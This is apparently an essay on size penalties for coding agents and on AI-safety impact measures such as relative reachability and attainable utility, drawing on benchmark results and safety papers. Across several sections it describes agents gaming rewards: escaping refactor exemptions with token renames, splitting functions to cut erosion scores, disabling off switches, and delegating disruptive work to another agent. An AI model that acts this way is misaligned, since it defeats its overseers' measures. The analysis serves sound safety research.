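Agents generally attempt a refactor when the request says exactly what to do. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) collects 100 large refactors from open-source projects, in which developers changed an average of 2,605 lines across 92 files. For each refactor, the researchers wrote rules that check whether the old code patterns are gone and the new ones are present. An agent's alignment score is the share of rules it satisfies, or zero if it causes a major regression in the project's tests.

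With a detailed description of the refactor, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89.0% of the rules and had an average alignment of 69.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67.0%, but its alignment was only 32.1% because it broke the tests more often. These agents lost most of their points by breaking the program, not by declining to refactor it.

A size penalty could discourage agents from refactoring. At 0.005 points per line, the average developer-written patch in *CodeTaste* would lose 13 points and earn only 1 for passing, so an agent would score higher by changing nothing. In the closest observed case, a Rust model that Zhong and colleagues trained to make small edits often skipped required renames that it had handled before that training.

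### Refactors that the agent has to propose

Agents do much worse when they have to work out which refactor the code needs. In another part of *CodeTaste*, the agents got only a short description of the area to improve, averaging 38 characters, and the best alignment score fell to 7.9%. Thillen and colleagues found that agents tended to make small, insufficient changes unless told to plan. One shortcut was to add a compatibility layer instead of updating hundreds of import statements.

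Writing a plan before editing raised GPT-5.2's alignment from 7.9% to 15.1%. Planning also made patches two to three times larger for three of the five agents, including GPT-5.2, so the original patches seem to have been small partly because the agents started editing before they had thought about the design. But the agents also fixated on details such as a misspelled class name, or ran search-and-replace commands that broke the code, so excessive restraint explains only some of the failures. The alignment score measures agreement with one developer's choice, and a different refactor might have been just as good.

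When fixing ordinary issues, agents refactor less often than developers do. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 3,691 agent patches for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring. Refactoring appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers'. The agents used older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't show how many of the developers' extra refactors were necessary.

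Agents do some refactoring. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,998 Java commits by agents and found that 26.1% explicitly targeted refactoring. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) cites this study for the claim that agents make only low-level edits, but in the study's current figures, edits confined to the inside of a method make up 27.6% of agents' refactors, only slightly more than the 24.4% for people. The commits don't show whether the agent or its user suggested the refactoring, so they are weak evidence that agents propose refactors on their own.

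### Duplicates and special cases

Agents often rewrite functions that the project already contains. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 75 chains of about five related tasks in Python libraries, with each task building on the agent's earlier work. An existing function counted as reimplemented if the new code didn't call it but called at least 80% of the functions it calls. The share of chains containing a reimplementation rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the fifth, while pass rates barely changed.

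The count is cumulative, so that rise doesn't show that agents get worse. A steady 13.8% chance on each task would produce about 52% by the fifth. The reuse rate is better evidence of a decline. Where the reference solution reused earlier functions, the rate at which agents reused their own fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over the chain, although the task descriptions listed the functions and the agents had opened nearly all of them.

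A size penalty would probably reduce this kind of duplication, because calling an existing function takes fewer lines than rewriting it. In the courier example, though, the shared steps are not yet in a function that new code can call, and extracting them makes the diff larger. Training with a size penalty could therefore lower total duplication while increasing the kind that only a refactor can remove.

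Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested agents in a setting closer to the courier example. Their benchmark has 36 programs that an agent writes from scratch and then extends, in 196 steps altogether. The specifications describe only what each program should do, so the agent chooses the design and has to live with it. The researchers measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, and erosion, the share of complexity that sits in already complex functions. For a function *f* with cyclomatic complexity *CC*(*f*), a count of the independent paths through its code, and *SLOC*(*f*) lines,

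mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √*SLOC*(*f*).

Erosion is the share of total function mass in functions with a complexity above 10. It rose in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%.

In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never extracted a helper function. The prompt had asked only for a correct program. A minimal-diff instruction might reinforce this habit, because once such branches exist, adding another pair is probably the smallest edit for each new option.

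Erosion also rose in 53% of the 473 human-written projects that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison. On average, agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in those projects, though the comparison is rough because the agents' programs were new and the human projects were established.

A prompt that asked for tidier code by listing wasteful patterns to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of fully correct steps also fell, from 29 to 18 out of 196. Even with the prompt, quality declined in most cases as the program grew. Running the same benchmark with a minimal-diff instruction would be a fairly simple way to test whether that instruction speeds up the decline.

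Reviewers may not correct the problem. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests add significantly more redundant code than people's, yet reviewers respond to them with fewer negative emotions. Agents may add redundant code partly because they lack context about the rest of the repository, but the evidence is weak. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers have to point agents to code outside the change more often as repositories grow, but it found a similar rise in people's pull requests.

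### What untidy code costs later

The best direct test of the effect on later maintenance found little harm from untidy code itself. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. They had the same agent make the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own.

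Agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code instead of the developers'. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass, but two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed some of those tests. When the inherited code passed them all and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

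Broken or missing behaviour therefore seems to have caused most of the harm. This makes omitted fixes a more pressing concern for a size penalty than avoided refactors, at least over a few tasks. The test is weaker evidence about refactors whose benefits come slowly, because it covers only two later tasks, and the refactor in the courier example needs six features to break even. Pan and colleagues also left out commits that only refactored code, and the median developer patch changed just 17 lines outside the tests.

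*SlopCodeBench* similarly found almost no correlation between erosion and the pass rate on the next step (−0.02), and a weak one between erosion and the cost of running the agent on that step (0.17). The program's total length correlated more strongly with that cost (0.50). Harder tasks may simply involve longer programs, but repeated copying also makes a program longer.

### The case for restraint

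A refactor that passes the tests can still change what the program does. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify small Python programs or make them faster, and to return a program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. The researchers then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs.

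Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently on at least one input. Of these 933 rewrites, 202 passed the existing tests, which is about 6% of all the rewrites in the analysis. GPT-4o did best of the six models, all well behind current ones, so these rates may not apply to today's agents. But the programs were much simpler than a real repository, and the error rate was highest on the most complex of the three datasets.

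Unrequested restructuring also wastes reviewers' time. Tian and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. In another case, the task was to increase a timeout in a test, and a developer had to tell the agent to "limit the changes to absolute minimum". In the Java patches they studied, mixing refactoring into a fix was associated with code that failed to compile, but not significantly with whether the patch resolved the issue.

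Size rarely seems to be the main reason for rejecting a pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that 3.3% of rejected agent pull requests were too large or complex to review effectively.

Much of the trouble comes from mixing refactoring with other work. Horikawa and colleagues found that 36.6% of the refactoring operations in agents' commits were in commits that did not explicitly target refactoring, so a reviewer may not expect them. The essay *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* recommends shipping the fix first, then the redesign as a separate series of changes. The reviewer can then check a three-line fix without searching for it among hundreds of moved lines, and the fix doesn't have to wait for the redesign.

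### Exempting refactors from the penalty

A trainer could drop the size penalty on tasks that ask for a refactor. This is safe only if someone labels the tasks before the agent starts, because the agent can influence a label that depends on the finished patch.

A size penalty that exempts refactoring could be easy to escape. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as refactoring if its message matched one of 87 phrases, including word stems as common as "Fix" and "Add", and a detection tool found at least one refactoring. This rule works for a survey, because the agents had no reason to game it. If the same rule decided whether the penalty applied, an agent could escape it by renaming one variable and mentioning the change in the commit message.

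Another option is to score structural and behavioural changes separately. The agent would submit the refactor as one patch that must leave behaviour unchanged, then add the feature in a second. If only the second patch were penalised, the agent would earn 0.975 for adding the first courier with the refactor and 0.875 for adding it by copying. But it would then refactor even if no more couriers were coming, because 120 unpenalised lines would save 20 penalised ones. Penalising structural lines at a reduced rate would prevent this in the courier example only if that rate were more than a sixth of the normal one.

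An agent could also use the exempt patch to hide a change in behaviour. Tests alone missed about a fifth of such changes in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment. Comparing outputs on generated inputs would catch more of them, but that is harder to do for code that changes a database or calls outside services.

### Size budgets by task type

In Pan and colleagues' maintenance tasks, the developers' patches have a median of 17 lines, while the refactors in *CodeTaste* average 2,605. No single limit suits both, so a trainer could set a separate budget for each type of task, based on the size of past changes of that type.

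The right type may not be clear until someone has read the code. *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* describes a planning tool that failed to display some message drafts. It looked like a small bug, and making the tool recognize one more section heading would have fixed the reported case. The real problem was the assumption that drafts always appear under a fixed heading, so the eventual fix made the tool search the whole document. A user who had labelled this a bug and set a three-line budget would probably have got the narrow fix.

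The agent could instead keep the small budget by default and ask for a larger one when it finds a reason to refactor. The request adds nothing to the diff, so a size penalty doesn't discourage it. But if a larger budget makes tasks easier to pass, an agent in training may learn to ask every time, and a busy user may approve without checking. The person or program that grants the request therefore needs evidence, such as the duplicated code and the features that will use the new function.

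For agents that only follow instructions, a written rule may be enough. Under the coding guideline *Minimal but Complete*, a diff should be the smallest that serves one purpose and includes the code, tests and documentation needed for it. The agent decides what the purpose requires, so the rule would be easier to game if it were used in a training reward.

### Scoring the cost of later changes

A trainer could adapt Pan and colleagues' method to measure directly how much extra work a change causes later. After each attempt, an agent would do several more tasks on the resulting code, and the reward would depend partly on how many it solved and how much code it had to change. In the courier example, a reward covering more than six couriers would favour the refactor without anyone having to classify the task.

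Testing each attempt on later tasks would take a lot of compute. With 16 attempts per task and six later tasks for each attempt, every training example would need 96 extra runs. The signal may also be weak, since Pan and colleagues could not detect a disadvantage from agent-written code that passed its earlier tests. An agent that learned to predict the later tasks could build their features in advance, so the trainer would have to vary those tasks and keep them hidden.

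Code-quality scores are easier to compute. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) cites research in which files with poor code-health scores had more defects and took longer to develop. But an agent can game these scores too. Under the erosion formula, splitting a function with a complexity of 12 into two functions that each score below 10 removes its whole contribution to the erosion score, even if the split makes the code harder to follow.

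## Impact measures and the choice of what to penalise

Exempting refactors or giving each type of task its own budget changes the penalty per line, but the penalty still depends on how many lines the agent changes. Before coding agents existed, AI safety researchers were debating the more basic question of what quantity to penalise if an agent should change no more of the world than its task requires. A formula for that quantity is called an impact measure. Most experiments on impact measures used small simulated grids, so the applications to code below are inferences from the formulas unless they cite a study of language-model agents.

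### From low impact to attainable goals

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful AI to stay safe even if its designers gave it a careless goal. An AI told to filter spam, for instance, could succeed by shutting down the internet. The list of forbidden side effects would grow with the AI's power, so they propose a single general penalty instead:

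*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the AI's impact and *μ* is a weight. The score is capped but the impact is not, so that no success at the task can outweigh an arbitrarily large impact.

To calculate *R*, they compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which nobody ever switched it on. Every action moves some atoms, so an exact comparison would always find a difference. One of their proposals therefore describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one combination of values for these facts, then

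*R* = max |P(*V* given on) − P(*V* given off)|,

where the maximum is over all combinations. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing at least some of the facts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such penalties into two parts that they could test separately. The **baseline** is a reference state, and the **deviation measure** is the distance between it and the current state. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus *β* · *d*(*s*; *b*), where *s* is the current state, *b* the baseline, *d* the deviation measure and *β* a weight. The agent can still gain from doing necessary damage if the task reward exceeds the penalty. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but an agent crossing a room can walk around a vase. A suitable *β* makes the penalty larger than the small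 gain from a shortcut that breaks the vase, but smaller than the large reward for the omelette.

A simple deviation measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, asks how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let reach(*x*, *y*) be the expected value of *γ*<sup>N</sup>, where *N* is the number of steps from state *x* to state *y* by the best route and *γ* is a discount slightly below 1. If there is no route, it is 0. Then

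*d*<sub>RR</sub>(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>y</sub> max(reach(*b*, *y*) − reach(*s*, *y*), 0),

where the sum is over all states in the set *S*. This is the average loss of reachability, and states that have become easier to reach don't make up for the ones that have become harder.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent is not pursuing. *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

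penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*).

The scale can be the sum of the *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅), which makes the penalty a share of everything the agent could have achieved by doing nothing. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designer cares about. In Turner and colleagues' grids, five randomly generated goals were enough. They take this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others.

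The absolute value means that the agent is also penalised for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues chose it to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

*Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a later series of posts written under a pen name by *Conservative Agency*'s first author, argues that an event has impact because it changes what somebody is able to get, so the state of the world is the wrong thing to measure. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but matter to no one, whereas losing your keys moves only a few grams of metal and can ruin your day. The argument relies on intuitions about what feels like a big deal, so it gives a reason to prefer measures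 of ability but doesn't show that anyone can compute them for a real system.

### Diff size as an impact measure

A size penalty also has a baseline, which is the repository as the agent found it, and a deviation measure, which is the amount of changed text. Zhu and colleagues' excess distance keeps both and adds an allowance the size of the reference patch.

*Reframing Impact* would class diff size as a measure of world state, and it is a narrow one. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to measure billions of variables so that a large effect would show up in some of them. A line count reduces the tracked files to a single number and leaves out everything else.

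*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same flaw in a chemical plant. An AI that runs the plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not help, because with a high weight the AI would shut the plant down, and with a lower one it would still choose the toxic reaction.

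### A long rename and a short deletion

Suppose an agent working on the shop's software considers two changes. One renames a function throughout the project. This alters 400 lines, but a single command can reverse it. The other adds one line to a script that runs at every deployment. That line deletes all past orders from the live database, which has no backup.

Scoring these two changes with relative reachability requires a model of the world. The smallest useful model has four states, since the function has either its old or its new name and the orders either exist or don't. Renaming the function, renaming it back and deleting the orders each take one step, and deleted orders can't be restored. The discount *γ* is 0.99, and the baseline is the state before either change.

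For attainable utility, suppose there are four auxiliary goals: refunding a past order, preparing last year's accounts, fixing a date bug and adding a courier. In the scores below, each goal is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it after deployment and 0 if it cannot.

| Measure | Rename | Deletion | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff size | 400 lines | 1 line | The text before and after |
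| Relative reachability | 0.005 | 0.50 | The possible states, and the agent's routes between them |
| Attainable utility, scaled | 0 | 0.50 | A set of goals, and how well the agent can still achieve each |

The rename is 400 times as large as the deletion by line count, but only a hundredth as large by relative reachability. The rename leaves all four states reachable, though two of them are one step further away. The deletion makes both states with orders permanently unreachable and the first two goals impossible.

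No weight on the line count can both allow the rename and prevent the deletion. At 0.005 points per line, the agent loses 2 points for the rename, twice what it earns for passing, and 0.005 points for the deletion. If the trainer raised the weight until the penalty for the deletion exceeded the reward for passing, the penalty for the rename would exceed 400 points.

Attainable utility ranks the changes correctly, but it doesn't forbid the deletion either. With Turner and colleagues' default *λ* of 0.67, the penalty for losing half of the attainable value is about a third of a point. An agent that earns 1 point for passing would choose any unpenalised way to pass that keeps the orders. If deleting them were the only way to pass, it would delete them.

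Both formal scores also depend on assumptions that someone must supply. If the agent could restore the orders from a backup in one step, the relative reachability score for the deletion would fall to 0.005, the same as for the rename. If the designer had listed only the two programming goals, the deletion's attainable utility score would be 0.

The measured impact also depends on when it is measured. Immediately after the agent adds the line, the orders are still there because the script hasn't run. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact when the agent acts, and by the time it breaks, the baseline, which updates at every step, also includes the broken vase. They solve this by simulating the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing further, and comparing the results.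 To detect the deletion, that simulation would have to include the shop's deployment system.

Even the rename may not stay reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back alone, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery with files, Git and a small database. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original contents but erased edits someone else had made since. A three-way merge kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph but left overlapping edits unresolved. In the database, removing a table the agent had created could also delete a row added later, even though the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted. Reversing the 400-line rename after a month would cause similar trouble if colleagues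 had since written code that uses the new name.

For a reviewer, however, the rename is the larger change, because somebody has to at least skim those 400 lines. Neither formal measure penalises that work unless the reviewer's time is among the auxiliary goals.

### Known failures and their counterparts in code

Turner and colleagues tested several versions of their penalty in five grids designed to expose bad incentives. The table covers four of the grids and shows whether each agent avoided the unwanted behaviour. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, while the inaction baseline uses the state that would exist if the agent had never acted.

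| Penalty | Does not trap a crate in a corner | Leaves its off switch alone | Does not undo its own rescue of a vase | Does not block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | No | Yes | No |
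| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The baseline seems to matter more than the choice between the two deviation measures. In Krakovna and colleagues' own grids, agents using relative reachability with a stepwise baseline avoided both undoing their work and interfering with others. The two groups disagree about the off switch, which Krakovna and colleagues' agents left alone under a starting-state baseline.

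**Undoing wanted effects.** In the vase grid, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A coding agent graded on its final patch can't gain this way, because undoing the fix makes the tests fail. The problem would appear only if a trainer gave the reward as soon as the tests first passed and measured the diff later.

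An agent should sometimes undo its own actions. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Deleting a temporary debugging script is similar. A diff measured at the end doesn't include the deleted script, so the agent isn't penalised for it. A stepwise count would include the script's lines twice, once when the agent adds them and once when it removes them. The starting-state baseline therefore suits code better than the stepwise one, although it did worse in the grids.

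**Blocking other people's changes.** A starting-state baseline penalises changes that the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where agents took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it. In most training environments nobody else edits the repository, so this failure does not arise. On a shared branch, a diff from the starting commit would include whatever colleagues had merged since, and an agent could shrink it by reverting their work. Comparing with the latest shared version removes that incentive. *FrogNano* found lines from the container's setup in its diffs, which is a milder case because an agent could lower its count by undoing part of that setup.

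**Ignoring magnitude.** Beyond its cap, a capped line penalty has the same flaw as the measure that treats one broken vase like a hundred.

A heavy penalty can lead an agent to do nothing. When the penalty weight *λ* was above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it every auxiliary goal. Similarly, a coding agent under a heavy size penalty may submit an empty patch. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that is dangerous, with no safe setting in between. This is less alarming for a size penalty, since a trainer can try several weights in disposable containers and compare pass rates, as Ke and colleagues did.

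Inaction can also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. An empty diff incurs no size penalty even while a server fills its disk, so the task reward has to give the agent a reason to act.

**Acting through another agent.** Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can still do, so an agent could build a second program to do disruptive work while keeping its own abilities close to the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a related risk, that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They also suggest using this effect deliberately. In their example, two AIs each compute one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid, and each coordinate is useless if the other AI is off.

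This kind of division is easy in code, because several patches that each look harmless can do harm together. A coding agent can also start a second agent that edits a different repository, which leaves the first agent's diff empty.

An impact penalty discourages good side effects along with bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the chemical plant's AI discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide but doesn't use it. A penalty on diff size similarly discourages a coding agent from adding a useful test that nobody requested.

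Two failures of the formal impact measures don't apply to penalties on diff size. First, a line count neither rewards nor discourages disabling an off switch, unless the switch is in a tracked file. Second, a measure that simulates a future in which the agent stops acting can misjudge a half-finished plan. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent jumps and, in the simulation, cannot prepare to land. A coding agent that has renamed a function but not yet updated its callers would appear to have permanently broken the program. Measuring the diff after the last edit avoids this.

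### Attempts with language-model agents

Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. A system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Turner and colleagues expected attainable utility to scale better because it needs only one learned value function per goal, and Lindner and colleagues mention later work in more complex environments. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes these measures as limited to relatively simple settings, partly because they require observable states. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls formalising low impact "elusive".

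Recent systems for language-model agents mostly borrow the idea of reversibility without computing either formula. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo each proposed call. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step, and blocks the proposed call if the score is below 0.80. Such a system would presumably allow the rename and block the deletion, but a person must first specify, for each domain, which tools undo which.

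Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer there without the gate, fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On the retail tasks it fell from 0.383 to 0.173. They note that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the experiment shows the loss in reward for a stronger agent more clearly than any harm the gate prevented.

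Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes of reversibility and require a person to approve those in the upper three. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the responsible action. Their gate would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. It would have interrupted harmless runs about as often, 1,904 times against 1,895. But all 11 extra catches came from treating web access as a possible way to leak data. When they counted web visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18, so the finer classes did not improve detection in this test.

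*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes closer to the original idea of subtracting points for side effects. Its language-model agents do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. With a penalty on such harm, agents caused it in 24.1% of the favours designed as traps, down from 43.9%, but they also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%). The penalty applied to a specific harm the researchers had defined, so the result is only weak evidence about a general measure of impact. Automatic reports of downstream errors seemed to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

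*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to patches for real repositories, replacing the values for auxiliary goals with scores from reviewing models. Other papers use related quantities for different purposes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility to work out how easily an agent can change course mid-task. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures an agent's influence over its future and treats more influence as a sign of capability rather than a reason for a penalty.

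None of these studies trains a coding agent with relative reachability or the original attainable utility penalty, and none compares either one with a penalty on diff size.

### The case for counting lines

Measuring diff size requires no model of the deployment system and no list of goals. Version control computes it almost instantly, and two people who run the same comparison get the same number. Reversibility is much harder to agree on. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, one author reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and only 75 of the ratings matched those already in their registry. A trainer who scores thousands of attempts needs a measure that is quick to compute and hard to dispute. Among patches for the same task, diff size also tracks review effort well.

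These advantages don't help with the deleted orders. The line count for that change is also exact and easy to compute, and it is 1. The orders are an omitted attribute in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and counting lines more carefully would not add them to the reward.

A separate rule for destructive actions could cover some of that gap. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones such as firing a weapon. Discouraging typical actions stops the agent from working, while discouraging atypical ones interferes much less. For a coding agent, editing lines is typical and deleting live records is atypical. A developer could require a tested backup or a person's approval before any command that deletes live data, and keep the size penalty only to limit the reviewer's work.

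Such a rule works only for dangers that someone has thought of. The deployment script might delete the orders through an ordinary-looking function call that no rule mentions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instead checks every change against what the user authorised. This avoids listing dangers, but someone has to specify what the user has authorised for every task.
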